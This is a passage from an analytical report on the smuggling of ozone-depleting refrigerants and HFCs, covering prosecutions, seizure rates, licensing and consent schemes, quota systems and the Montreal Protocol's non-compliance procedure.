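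The company pleaded guilty to 129 felony counts. In August 1997 the court fined it $37,372,826 and put it on probation for five years, according to EPA's *Corporation Fined $37 Million in CFC Case* (1997). The chief financial officer received 30 days in prison and the bookkeeper five years' probation, and each had to pay $15,000. Wood was sentenced to 37 months in prison, fined $375,000 and made to forfeit more than $13 million in assets, according to *Black Market CFCs/HCFCs and You*, a flyer warning refrigerant dealers.

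Together, the fines and forfeiture come to about $6.30 per pound smuggled. The gross margin at September 1995 prices was about $5.70 a pound, so the penalty, if the government collected it, exceeded the likely profit even before counting back taxes and prison.

Few other smugglers faced comparable penalties. By February 1998, the Justice Department had charged 62 individuals and seven businesses. Of the individuals, 56 had been convicted, more than 30 of them within the previous year. Fines and restitution totalled $58 million, but nearly two-thirds of that was the fine on Refrigeration U.S.A. One buyer prosecuted after an undercover sting got probation, community service and a $1,500 fine.

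The Environmental Investigation Agency gives later totals of 119 convicted defendants and 76 years of imprisonment, an average of under eight months each. It says these figures cover 1998 to mid-2003, though they may include earlier cases. Either way, a typical defendant could expect months in prison at most. For a large operator, the main risk was being punished as Roland Wood was.

### How much the authorities caught

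Chatterjee's figure of about 680 tons seized over three years is a metric conversion of the 1.5 million pounds that federal officials announced in January 1997. The seizures amounted to 4 to 8 per cent of the CFCs smuggled in over that period by the EPA study's estimates, and only 2.5 per cent if smugglers brought in 9,000 tonnes a year, as many officials believed.

Welch reports that Operation Cool Breeze seized over 500 tons in its first full year, two-thirds of the three-year total. If that year was 1995, the EPA study's figures imply a seizure rate of about 7 to 13 per cent. Welch also values the seizures at $40 million in lost tax, but at $5.35 a pound, the tax on 500 tons would have been only $5.35 million. The larger sum probably includes shipments that investigators traced but never recovered.

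Prosecutors traced far more CFCs than customs officers seized. Refrigeration U.S.A. smuggled about 3,600 tonnes, and three men and two companies pleaded guilty in Philadelphia in 1998 to bringing in another 680 tonnes from Britain. Together, the two cases involved more than six times the amount seized. Adding Henneberg's containers would raise that to about eleven times, although some of the same CFCs could be counted in both Florida cases, since she shipped refrigerant and Wood sold it.

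Large smugglers could still be caught when few shipments were seized, because they had to sell thousands of cylinders to real businesses and their false documents remained on file as evidence. Someone who smuggled eight cylinders in a car left almost no paper trail, but did little harm to the ozone layer.

### From Miami to the Mexican border

By early 1997, there were few seizures in Miami. Customs officials told Chatterjee that this might only mean that smugglers had changed their routes, and the officials turned their attention to Texas and California. The head of the Customs Service described a dramatic shift from Miami to the Mexican border. The Associated Press quoted the agency as saying that smuggling had moved to wherever the smugglers felt "least resistance".

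Court cases partly support this account. The cases that the Justice Department listed in February 1998 came from Texas, Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, but not from Florida. However, the list depends partly on where prosecutors looked, and the Brownsville scheme shows that smugglers were using Texas in 1995, before the nationwide crackdown. Some of the apparent shift may have been an existing route that investigators had only just noticed.

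Smuggling in Florida did not stop, but the known loads became much smaller:

| Court case | Route | CFC-12, pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Henneberg, 1995 | Sea freight, false transit papers | about 7,500,000 |
| Refrigeration U.S.A., 1997 | Sea freight, false bills of lading | over 8,000,000 |
| Fort Lauderdale, 2000 | False compartments in a boat | about 2,700 |
| Pompano Beach, 2002 | Illegal import; one man forfeited a pleasure boat | about 9,000 |

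EPA's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Smuggling Charges* (2000) and *Florida CFC Importer Pleads Guilty; Two Others Sentenced* (2002) describe the last two cases. The first two totals cover many shipments and the last two may each describe a single trip, so the table exaggerates the decline. Still, a smuggler who hid 90 cylinders in a boat probably could not safely send a container through the port of Miami.

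Smuggling also shifted between countries. Smugglers who had sent Russian CFCs through Europe to America turned increasingly to Chinese CFCs, many of which they sold in Europe. Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* describes how the black market also spread to developing countries after 1999, when those countries had to freeze their own consumption. Because smugglers could always find another port, these shifts strengthened Ozone Action's case for closing the CFC factories.

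### Europe's slower response

European governments were slow to look for smugglers. In September 1995, Britain had not yet passed the regulations setting penalties, so even a proven offender might have escaped punishment. An official at the environment department conceded to Schoon that there was probably some smuggling, but thought makers of CFC substitutes were exaggerating it.

The European Union set up a working group on the illegal CFC trade, then disbanded it in 1996 for lack of evidence. Low prices already pointed to a large black market, but proof required arrests, and governments had little reason to pay for investigations without proof. Brack warned officials that smuggling would keep getting worse until they made a major arrest.

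That arrest came in 1997, after a Belgian customer became suspicious of cylinders of CFCs from Taifun, a German company. Taifun had sold the CFCs as recycled material from German military stocks, but the cylinders had Chinese markings. Tests found no impurities, so the CFCs could not have been recycled. The customer told the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam. According to Process Engineering's *CFC smuggling ring broken by EU* (2000), this was the first success of the EU's anti-fraud unit against CFC smugglers, and Taifun had mislabelled 80 containers. A British sting operation also made news that year.

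Over three years, Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons. It declared them as R-227, a legal substitute that no Chinese factory was making at the time. A check on what China produced would have exposed the fraud at the first shipment.

In 2001, the director of the German company Taifun received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. Taifun reportedly charged $35 a kilogram for CFCs that cost $2. At those prices, its gross margin on 650 tonnes would be over $21 million, about 100 times the fine.

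The Environmental Investigation Agency did some of the investigative work that governments had neglected. It published a report on the European black market, *Chilling Facts About A Burning Issue*. In September 1997 it presented its undercover findings to the Meeting of the Parties, which agreed that year to require import and export licences.

The EU's most effective measure was probably its ban on the sale and use of CFCs, which was in place by 2001 with a few exceptions. Clark and Newman observe that the ban made illegal dealing easier to spot. Before it, an inspector who found CFC-12 on sale had to prove where it came from. Afterwards, the sale itself was normally an offence, and a recycling certificate no longer helped the seller. Enforcement was still incomplete. Refrigeration companies in Denmark reported finding CFC-12 from Lithuania, Poland and Russia in cylinders labelled HCFC-22.

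### Policing or falling demand

Policing probably explains much of the drop in American smuggling in the 1990s, but it did not end the trade. Welch and the Environmental Investigation Agency both credit enforcement, and the data on quantities and prices support them. The EPA study estimated that illegal imports halved between 1994–95 and 1996–97. Meanwhile, the price of CFC-12 rose sharply, when it should have fallen if car owners had needed less refrigerant. The end of legal production helps explain the increase, but a higher price should have attracted more smugglers. Smuggling must therefore have become harder or riskier, and Cool Breeze is the obvious candidate for the cause.

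Europe offers a rough comparison with the United States because it did little policing before 1997. By the Dehon Group's estimates, illegal sales there fell by 19 per cent from 1995 to 1996, while the whole market shrank by 32 per cent. Falling demand could evidently reduce smuggling without many arrests, though the drop was smaller than in the United States. The periods differ and both sets of estimates are uncertain, so the comparison cannot show how much of the American decline was due to policing.

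Demand matters more for the later years, because each scrapped car with an old air conditioner permanently reduced it. Smuggling continued despite the convictions until enough of these cars were gone. In 1999 the EPA still reported prices of up to $30 a pound, and in 2001 Clark and Newman still considered the United States a lucrative market for smugglers.

The prosecutions of the 1990s did not deter people from smuggling the next refrigerant, HCFC-22. When the United States restricted it, many air conditioners still needed it, and importers returned to false declarations, mixed containers and transit fraud. In 2010, American authorities acted against Kroy Corporation, which had illegally imported 418 tonnes.

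## What import and export licensing changed

In the 1990s, customs officers who were suspicious of a CFC shipment got little help from the exporting country. To calculate consumption, the Protocol required each country to report its total imports and exports, but not which countries it traded with. If a country reported exporting 500 tonnes, nobody could tell from the figures which countries should have reported importing them.

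World totals of reported trade were not a reliable guide to smuggling. According to the 2006 study by Brack and colleagues, countries reported 89,301 tonnes of CFC exports and 88,094 tonnes of imports in 1997, a gap of only 1.4 per cent at a time when smugglers were moving perhaps 20,000 tonnes a year. In 1998 imports exceeded exports by 5,599 tonnes, and in 1999 exports exceeded imports by 17,271 tonnes. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a world total, and CFCs that smugglers declare as HCFC-22 on both export and import are missing from both CFC totals.

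In 1995 the Parties asked exporting countries to report where their shipments went, and agreed to add licensing to the treaty within two years, which they did in the Montreal Amendment of 1997. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4B* gave each Party until 1 January 2000 to start licensing imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed substances. Developing countries could wait until 2002 for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and until 2005 for HCFCs. Officers could now seize a shipment entering or leaving a country simply because it had no licence.

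The Amendment bound only the countries that ratified it, and by August 2001 just 63 had done so. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/35* records 124 Parties to the Amendment with licensing systems in 2006, and its *Decision XX/14* records 159 two years later. Countries designed their own systems, and in 2006 many still issued no export licences. Article 4B also did not cover goods in transit, which smugglers had used heavily in Miami.

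### One shipment, step by step

*Enforcement Strategies for Combating the Illegal Trade in HCFCs and Methyl Bromide* (Grabiel and Comerford, 2013) describes Argentina's online licensing system, which requires a separate licence for each shipment. The government's ozone office checks each application against the importer's quota for the year and usually decides within one or two days. The importer must later confirm what became of the chemicals. If a licence is not used within 20 days of the expected date, the office receives an alert.

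Before a shipment leaves, the exporting government can use informal prior informed consent (iPIC), a voluntary scheme that UNEP put online in 2006, to ask the importing government whether it wants the goods. Each government lists its eligible traders, and officials query individual shipments. According to UNEP OzonAction's *The Informal Prior-Informed Consent*, 112 countries and the European Union belonged to the scheme in October 2025. In 2023 and 2024, members checked about 250,000 tonnes and rejected 1,895 tonnes. Some importers had exceeded their quota or had no licence, and others had presented a forged one.

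The rejected shipments were under 1 per cent of the total, but members never told UNEP what happened to another 42 per cent. Members also checked only 113,700 tonnes in 2024, about 18 per cent of the exports that countries reported that year. The scheme can stop only shipments declared as a controlled substance, and a smuggler who labels CFC-12 as something else has no reason to ask for consent.

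At the border, customs officers compare the goods with the licence. In the EU, an officer who enters the customs code for an ozone-depleting substance sees a prompt to check for a licence. Argentina examines the papers of every shipment and the contents of those that match a risk profile. When people in the trade told its ozone office that a mixture containing HCFC-22 might be being passed off as HFC-134a, a legal substitute, the office wrote a risk profile for the product and customs stopped the next consignment. In 2010, Kenyan officers taking random samples at Mombasa found two tonnes of unauthorised CFCs from China and sent them back at the importer's expense.

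Each government reports its trade to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, after the year ends. The Parties added destination countries to the export form in 2005. Since 2013, importers have also had the option of naming source countries. For 2024, exporters named the destination of 99 per cent of their exports by weight, while importers named the source of 72 per cent of their imports, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

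The secretariat then sends each side the other's figures. In May 2026 it gave 161 importing countries the totals that exporters had reported shipping to them in 2024. It also offered 71 exporting countries the matching import figures, but only 25 asked for them. By then, shipments from January 2024 were more than two years old, and the chemicals in them were probably already in air conditioners.

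Brack and colleagues had proposed a faster method in 2006, in which a central clearing house would match export and import records shipment by shipment. The Parties supported the idea in principle the following year. But the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) says that the Parties then turned their attention away from illegal trade and never carried out most of the study's recommendations.

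### What a mismatch can reveal

Nepal is a clear example of how trade figures can reveal diversion. Clark and Newman report that it imported more than 422 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances between January 1999 and June 2000. It used only about 50 tonnes a year, or about 75 tonnes over those eighteen months, which leaves nearly 350 tonnes unexplained.

EIA's investigators traced the surplus to towns on the Indian border. India charged a 54 per cent import tax on CFCs, while Nepal charged about 5 per cent. Traders landed the cylinders at Indian ports and sent them across India to Nepal under customs seal, which avoided the Indian tax. They then carried the CFCs back over the border in sacks, on rickshaws and by public bus. European factories had made much of this gas legally, under the basic domestic needs allowance.

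Comparing exports with imports might have shown nothing wrong here, because the importers had declared the goods to Nepal's customs. The evidence of diversion came from comparing imports with how much the country could plausibly use.

In other cases the exporter's and importer's figures disagree. Brack and colleagues cite a UNEP study that found gaps of up to 2,000 tonnes of CFCs a year between the figures of trading partners in Asia and the Pacific. The missing imports sometimes exceeded 70 per cent of the importing country's consumption. Smuggling could explain this, but so could poor record-keeping. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/12* mentions incomplete data, traders who broke domestic rules without criminal intent, and shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next.

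Almost fifty countries imported less than one container of CFCs (about 15 tonnes) in 2004. If one ship was a fortnight late, such a small importer's figures for the year could be entirely wrong.

Transit causes similar confusion. If an exporter names Singapore as the destination but Singapore treats the cargo as in transit, Singapore reports no import to match the export. Customs officers also enter wrong codes, especially for mixtures.

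If a late ship causes a gap between reported exports and imports, the gap should reverse the following year. Steady diversion produces a gap in the same direction every year, but so does a customs office that always uses the wrong code. EIA's *Loopholes & ODS illegal trade threaten ozone layer recovery* describes large differences between China's reported exports of HCFC-22 and its partners' reported imports. EIA suspected that importers were declaring the gas as HFC-134a. Customs seizures of mislabelled cylinders supported that explanation, which the trade figures alone could not have established.

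### CFC smuggling in developing countries

Developing countries had to freeze their CFC consumption in July 1999, just as policing and the EU's ban on use were making rich countries harder for smugglers to supply. Within two years, Clark and Newman reported smuggling in India, Pakistan, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam.

Some countries entered the freeze with higher limits than they needed. Bangladesh imported 181 ODP tonnes in 1994 and 832 in 1997. Its limit was its average consumption for 1995–97, so the surge raised the amount it could lawfully import for years afterwards. Clark and Newman argue that this created a surplus for the black market, and Indian customs seized cylinders that had come through Bangladesh. Clark and Newman do not show that anyone inflated the limit on purpose.

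Licensing sometimes came too late to help. Nepal approved its licensing rules on 20 February 2001 and published them a week later. During that week, traders opened letters of credit for 368 tonnes, more than the rules would allow the country to import over the next ten years.

In Malaysia, the fraud deceived buyers as well as the government. Sellers labelled CFC-12, which cost $40 a cylinder, as HFC-134a, which cost $90. Testers checked 20 cylinders labelled HFC-134a and found that only two contained it.

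Brack and colleagues estimated in 2006 that smugglers were moving 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, worth $25 million to $60 million. They said this was 10 to 20 per cent of legitimate trade, a range based on seizures and market surveys in a few countries. But 7,000 tonnes is 10 per cent of the 70,078 tonnes the world produced in 2004, much of which never crossed a border. Countries reported only 37,415 tonnes of imports and 49,484 tonnes of exports. Taking 10 to 20 per cent of reported trade gives about 3,700 to 9,900 tonnes.

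The percentages are also uncertain. For India, the study estimated smuggling at about 900 tonnes in a year, or 20 per cent of national consumption, while Clark and Newman put almost the same quantity at 12 per cent. Philippine authorities estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of CFC shipments in 2002 arrived without permits, but Clark and Newman had earlier cited an estimate that illegal trade equalled 75 per cent of legitimate consumption.

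The strongest support for a high total comes from undercover meetings in 2005 with seven Chinese dealers who appeared to be exporting more than 8,000 tonnes a year illegally. The study equates this with 30 per cent of China's legal exports, but its footnote puts those exports at 7,364 tonnes, which is less than the illegal total. The dealers may also have exaggerated to impress a customer. One of them had used up his export licence and could not declare any more CFC exports, but he offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a.

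From 2006 to 2009, customs services in 21 countries worked together to intercept ozone-depleting substances and hazardous waste in Asia and the Pacific, and seized 796 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances. The phase-out itself had a larger effect, because smugglers lost their cheap legal source when developing countries stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses in 2010, though some Chinese factories later made CFC-11 in secret.

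### HFCs under quota

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but many warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the Parties agreed in the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs without banning them. Developed countries began cutting in 2019, and most developing countries froze their consumption in 2024.

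The European Union had started earlier, in 2015. It limits the total supply of HFCs and divides it among companies as tradable quotas. These are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a gas with a stronger warming effect uses more quota per kilogram. A kilogram of R404A, a common supermarket refrigerant, counts as 3.922 tonnes. At the average quota price of €16 a tonne in mid-2025, a company buying quota to import that kilogram would pay almost €63. For a kilogram of R449A, a newer blend that counts as 1.397 tonnes, it would pay about €22.

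Companies stockpiled HFCs before the system began, which kept supplies ample at first. Then the EU cut supply by 37 per cent in 2018, and around that time prices peaked at six to thirteen times their 2015 level. Smuggling surged, and much of it involved gases like R404A, which let a smuggler avoid the most quota cost per cylinder. R404A made up 35 per cent of the refrigerant seizures EIA recorded worldwide in 2020.

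EIA estimates that illegal trade in the EU equalled 20 to 30 per cent of legal trade in 2021. EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) cites industry estimates that appear similar but use a different base, "the market". The table converts them, assuming that this means legal and illegal sales together.

| Estimate | Illegal share of all sales | Illegal sales relative to legal sales |
|---|---|---|
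| EIA, EU, 2021 | 17–23% | 20–30% |
| European industry, EU, 2022 | up to 30% | up to 43% |
| Italian trade associations, Italy | nearly 50% | nearly 100% |

Industry groups have an interest in high figures because smugglers undercut their members, who estimated that they were losing up to €640 million a year in profit. EIA is not neutral either, because it campaigns for stricter enforcement. It gave no new estimate in its 2024 investigation, but its campaigner Fionnuala Walravens told reporters that "very little has changed", according to TRT World.

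European authorities seized more than 918 tonnes of HFCs between 2018 and 2020, equivalent to 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. EIA's estimate of smuggling in 2021 alone is equivalent to roughly 20 to 30 million tonnes. If smuggling was at that level in all three earlier years, the authorities caught about 3 or 4 per cent of it, no better than the Americans had done with CFCs. Penalties were also often small. In 2020 an HFC producer's representative said that one shipment could make a profit of €200,000, while the fine could be as little as €5,000.

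### The 2024 regulation and recent cases

Until recently, some importers brought HFCs through customs without quota. The EU's revised regulation, adopted in 2024, provides for customs officers to check an importer's remaining quota in real time. It also requires sellers to take back empty cylinders and bans more uses of the most damaging HFCs and more types of equipment that need them.

EIA credits the regulation with reducing open sales of the strongest HFCs, but in 2025 its investigators still found several Italian traders willing to discuss illegal supplies. One company's representative claimed that it exceeded its quota and obtained HFCs through Bulgaria and Romania. Italian authorities linked another firm, which was on the European Commission's list of quota holders, to a seizure of 14 tonnes that spring. Other sellers passed off new HFCs as reclaimed, as European smugglers had done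 with CFCs thirty years earlier.

Smuggling continued through 2026. Katsaros (2026), in *ΑΑΔΕ*, reports that in August Greek customs seized 1,296 cylinders of illegal refrigerant at the Turkish and North Macedonian borders, and that the importers had evaded more than €338,000 in duties on them. In November, a team of reporters found sellers on Alibaba, Facebook Marketplace and Made-in-China who would ship HFCs to Europe without asking for the required documents. Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases* describes supply routes from China through the Balkans and eastern Europe. The older HCFCs are also still sold on the black market. In *Cold play*, Ngwenya (2026) describes buying a cylinder of HCFC-22 for cash from an unregistered dealer in Durban.

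The United States set up a task force in 2021, before HFC smuggling could grow as it had in Europe. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act requires US importers of HFCs to hold allowances. In its first year, the task force stopped illegal imports equivalent to almost 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EPA also cancelled allowances for more than five million tonnes over suspected violations. By March 2023, it had fined three companies a total of over $900,000 for failing to report imports.

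Criminal cases have followed. William Randolph Hires, the head of a Georgia air-conditioning company, pleaded guilty in February 2026 to importing R-410A without allowances. Prosecutors had charged him in connection with 500 cylinders. Refindustry's *EIA Bulletin Highlights U.S. Illegal HFC Import Cases* (2026) also mentions a defendant sentenced for smuggling HFCs by vehicle.

Governments now report more smuggling cases to each other. According to Refindustry's *EIA reports refrigerant smuggling cases ahead of Montreal Protocol meeting*, 18 countries reported more than 320 cases, involving 751 tonnes, between April 2025 and July 2026. From 2002 to early 2023, the secretariat received reports of only 559 cases, involving about 1,781 tonnes. The increase probably reflects better reporting more than a sudden rise in smuggling. Using public sources, EIA counted 5,866 tonnes for the earlier period,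 more than three times what governments had disclosed.

### Quotas compared with bans

A quota leaves a legal market in which smuggled goods are hard to recognise. The EU's ban on selling CFCs made illegal dealing easier to spot, but inspectors have no such clue when an HFC is still legal to sell, and only the importer has to prove that a cylinder is linked to a quota. EIA wants the EU to require this proof throughout the supply chain, and American officials have considered a similar tracking system.

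Licensed companies can also smuggle. They have the customers, the paperwork and a reason to import the gas, so a few extra containers attract little attention. Walravens considers it much easier to exceed a quota than to smuggle without one, because the excess is "so hard to prove". Real-time checks should help with shipments that a company declares correctly, but not with those it declares under another name.

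A quota lets regulators penalize companies by taking away their allowances. The EPA could do this over a suspected violation, whereas the CFC prosecutions of the 1990s had to end in a conviction or guilty plea before a smuggler paid a fine. The threat works only on companies that have allowances to lose, so it would not have deterred someone who brought in HFCs by car.

The market price of quota can also help identify illegal sales, and a ban provides no such price. If quota for a kilogram of R404A costs €63 and a trader sells the gas for less, the trader probably has no quota for it, unless the Commission allocated the quota directly. The price of quota is also the amount a smuggler saves by evading the limit. If the 14 tonnes seized in Italy had all been R404A, the quota would have cost almost €880,000.

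Because a quota allows some legal supply, smugglers may take a smaller share of the market than under a ban. EIA's estimate of HFC smuggling in 2021 works out at about a fifth of European sales, while the Dehon Group put the illegal share of CFC sales at 57 to 68 per cent just after production ended. These are rough estimates for different chemicals, and the Italian figure for HFCs is much closer to the CFC range. The share could also rise as the quota shrinks. The EU will cut its HFC quota by nearly half in 2027, and EIA expects higher prices and more smuggling unless owners replace their equipment quickly enough to reduce demand.

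## How the non-compliance procedure works

Licences and customs checks help governments catch illegal traders. When a country exceeds its limit under the Protocol, the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments, examines the facts and recommends a response to the yearly Meeting of the Parties. The Committee has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. It relies mainly on questions, publicity and offers of help. If these fail, the Parties can suspend the country's trade in controlled substances.

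### From Article 8 to the 1998 rules

The 1987 treaty contained almost nothing about enforcement. Article 8 only required the Parties to approve, at their first meeting, procedures for determining non-compliance and dealing with the countries responsible. The United States had proposed a detailed procedure late in the negotiations. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure* that some European delegates saw the proposal as a tactic to clutter the agenda, and there was no time left to work it out.

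In 1989 the Parties asked a group of legal experts, chaired by Patrick Széll, to draft a non-compliance procedure. The Parties adopted an interim version in 1990, with a five-member committee. Norway and others wanted a tougher procedure, so the group continued drafting. The interim years offered few lessons because the first committee did very little. In 1992 the Parties adopted the full procedure, with a ten-member committee and a list of possible responses to non-compliance.

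The modest 1998 revision gave the Secretariat at most six months to pass a complaint to the Committee, whether or not the accused country had replied. It also told the Committee to identify the facts and possible causes of each case as best it could, and asked members to keep the same representative throughout their term. The changes to membership originated in a recommendation the Committee made in 1993, according to UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002).

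### Who sits on the Committee, and how a case begins

The Meeting of the Parties elects the ten members for two years, with seats spread across the world's regions, and a member may serve a second term. Members represent their governments and do not sit as independent experts. In July 2026 they were Azerbaijan, Benin, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon, Montenegro, the Netherlands, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Two Eastern European countries had sought the same seat that year, so the Parties held an extraordinary meeting to settle the matter. The Ozone Secretariat warned that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's history, but the Parties reached agreement without one.

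A government may not help write or adopt a recommendation on its own case. When the Committee discussed countries that had missed a deadline for reporting HFC data, the delegates of Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

A case can begin in three ways:

- Another Party may complain in writing, with supporting evidence. The Secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks, and the accused country normally has three months to reply.
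- The Secretariat may notice a possible breach while preparing its report on countries' data. It can ask for an explanation, and if it gets no answer within three months or cannot resolve the matter, it informs the Committee.
- A country may report itself if it concludes that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

Governments seem very reluctant to accuse each other of non-compliance. None had done so by the end of 1995, when Russia and four other countries became the first to report themselves, and the Committee's July 2026 report mentions no such complaint. Almost every case now starts when the Secretariat compares a country's figures with its limit, though Israel reported itself in 2025.

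The Committee may request more information through the Secretariat and exchange information with the Multilateral Fund. It may gather facts inside a country only if that country invites it. It can ask a government to send a representative but cannot force it to. San Marino, for example, should have reported on its HFC licensing system by July 2021. It has not answered the Secretariat's letters or the Committee's invitation, although the official who receives those letters submits the country's data every year.

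After discussing a case, the Committee makes a recommendation, often as a draft decision, which only the Meeting of the Parties can adopt. Under the 1992 rules, the Parties should receive the Committee's report six weeks before they meet. In 2025, however, the Committee's autumn session ended on 1 November and the Parties convened on 3 November. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) is dated 12 November, after the Parties' meeting had ended. With so little time, the Parties can hardly reopen a case, and they probably follow the Committee in most cases. Victor found that up to 1995 they adopted its recommendations largely unchanged, except for one on exports from Russia and its neighbours.

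### The list of possible responses

The "indicative list of measures" that the Parties adopted in 1992 has three items:

- **A:** assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data.
- **B:** cautions.
- **C:** suspension of specific rights and privileges under the Protocol, including those that concern production, consumption, trade, technology transfer and funding.

Under item C, the Parties can withdraw benefits that the treaty provides. A country could lose access to the Multilateral Fund, for example, or its right to trade in a controlled chemical with other members. The list does not include fines. It is only indicative, so the Parties do not have to use any of the measures on it.

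Széll's group had instructions to look for stronger measures, but its members could agree only on this list. Victor attributes this partly to a few developing countries, mostly in Latin America, that distrusted a strict process. He also says the United States became less supportive from 1990 because it regarded its payments to the Multilateral Fund as voluntary and did not want to be found in non-compliance over them.

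The Protocol's strictness was another obstacle. Many developing countries had joined to avoid the ban on trade with non-members, without knowing how they would meet their limits. The treaty did not let them opt out of particular obligations, so they had good reason to keep the penalties for missing them light. Széll concluded that the stricter a treaty's obligations are, the weaker its supervision tends to be. Victor agrees that this happened with the Protocol but thinks governments could avoid it elsewhere by negotiating obligations and enforcement together.

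Victor advised using the threat to cut off funds sparingly, because if enough developing countries lost their funding, they might make and use CFCs outside the treaty.

### Early cases, 1990–1995

Victor studied the Committee's first five years using interviews and its meeting reports. He counted the lines each report devoted to general matters and to particular countries. By his count, country cases took up 22 per cent of the substantive text in April 1992 and 84 per cent in December 1995.

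Most of the early cases concerned missing data. Without baseline figures, nobody could work out a country's limit or confirm that it qualified for Article 5 status. In 1993 and 1994 the Committee invited the countries with the worst records to explain themselves in person:

| | 1993 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries invited | 9 | 7 |
| Did not appear | 3 | 2 |
| Supplied data at the meeting or shortly before | 5 | 3 |

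Half of the sixteen invitations produced data, though Iran and Syria are each counted in both years. The meetings gave officials a deadline, and some probably wanted to avoid embarrassment. But the Multilateral Fund was also paying developing countries to collect data, and Victor considers this more important than the Committee's questions. He found no case in which publicity alone changed a government's behaviour much. Environmental groups might have added pressure, but the Committee refused to admit one in June 1995, and few were active in the countries concerned.

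The Committee went further with Mauritania. In 1994 the Parties had decided to cut off funding to developing countries that failed to report baseline data within a year of receiving approved programmes and administrative help. Mauritania did not report, and in late 1995 the Committee recommended withdrawing the country's Article 5 status, which entitled it to funding and later phase-out dates. Mauritania sent in the data within days, before the Parties could adopt the recommendation.

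The timing is strong evidence that the threat worked. But this was a single case, and the Committee was asking for something fairly easy. The Protocol accepts estimates where a country has no real data, and consultants paid by the Fund often prepared them. Closing a factory would have been much harder. The threat also applied only to baseline data and only to countries eligible for money from the Fund.

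Victor concluded that soft methods such as discussion and publicity worked when compliance was easy, but that in harder cases they needed what he called a "hard edge", meaning political or economic pressure. He did not expect the indicative list to provide that pressure, since in his view the list had not affected any country's behaviour and never would.

### From a reported excess to a closed case

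Developing countries' limits began to take effect in 1999, and the Committee has since developed a routine for countries that exceed them. Each country must report each year's figures by the end of the following September. If the figures are above its limit, the Secretariat asks the country why.

The figures often turn out to be wrong. By July 2026, six countries with possible breaches had sent in corrected data. One was Zambia, whose reported HFC consumption for 2023 was 23 per cent above its limit. Its officials found that in the 2024 data they had counted both refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients. The corrected figures put Zambia within its limit, and the Committee took no further action.

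A country may also argue that its limit is wrong because the baseline used to set it is too low. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), the Parties revised the baseline data of eleven countries in November 2025. For Bosnia and Herzegovina and for Morocco, the change turned a possible breach into compliance.

Raising a baseline would be an easy way to escape a limit, so the Committee asks for evidence such as invoices, customs papers and surveys. It judged Armenia's evidence insufficient at four meetings in a row. Mali wants to raise its baseline by 273.5 per cent, but it supplied only signed declarations from importers, because conflict had disrupted record-keeping. Even with that increase, its 2024 consumption would be almost a fifth over the limit.

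If a country did exceed its limit, the Parties ask it for a plan of action with yearly targets. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean country, first proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The Parties considered this too slow, and the country then submitted a shorter plan. The table compares its HFC consumption with its limit of 25,280 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Year | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Compared with the limit |
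|---|---|---|
| 2024, reported | 45,975 | 82% over |
| 2025, reported | 17,599 | 30% under |
| 2026, target | 36,002 | 42% over |
| 2027, target | Protocol limit | At or below |

The government had restricted imports so sharply in 2025 that repair firms struggled to meet demand. The new plan therefore allows consumption to rise above the limit again for a year. In return, the government promises to enforce import quotas more strictly and require training for technicians. In July 2026 the Committee sent the plan to the Parties as a draft decision.

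Under the draft, the Parties would treat the country as a member in good standing as long as it meets its targets, and it would continue to receive assistance under item A. The draft also includes a standard warning under item B that if the country fails to return to compliance, the Parties will consider measures under item C. One possibility is to end its supply of HFCs, so that exporters "do not contribute to a continuing situation of non-compliance".

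Such a cut-off is a serious threat to a country that imports all its refrigerant, but a country with its own factories could keep producing. The standard warning does not mention closing those factories.

The Parties close a case when the data show that a country has met its commitments. In 2015 they noted Libya's plan to start complying with its HCFC limits in 2022, and they closed the case in November 2025. Even the early stages can take years. Tajikistan exceeded its HFC limit in 2023, but the Parties did not declare it in non-compliance until November 2025. By July 2026 it had still not submitted a plan.

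### The first trade suspension

In November 2025 the Parties suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other members. The Ozone Secretariat describes this as the first decision to apply item C, 33 years after the Parties adopted the list. The Secretariat evidently does not count the limits the Parties placed on Russian exports in 1995.

North Korea had not exceeded its 2024 limits by much compared with several other countries:

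| Country and substance | Excess in 2024 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, HCFC consumption | 1% | Trade suspended |
| North Korea, HCFC production | 21% | Trade suspended |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, HFCs | 82% | Plan sent to the Parties |
| Israel, HCFCs | 171% | Plan sent to the Parties |
| Cabo Verde, HFCs | 180% | No reply; Committee requests an explanation |
| Mali, HFCs | 343% | Committee requests more evidence |

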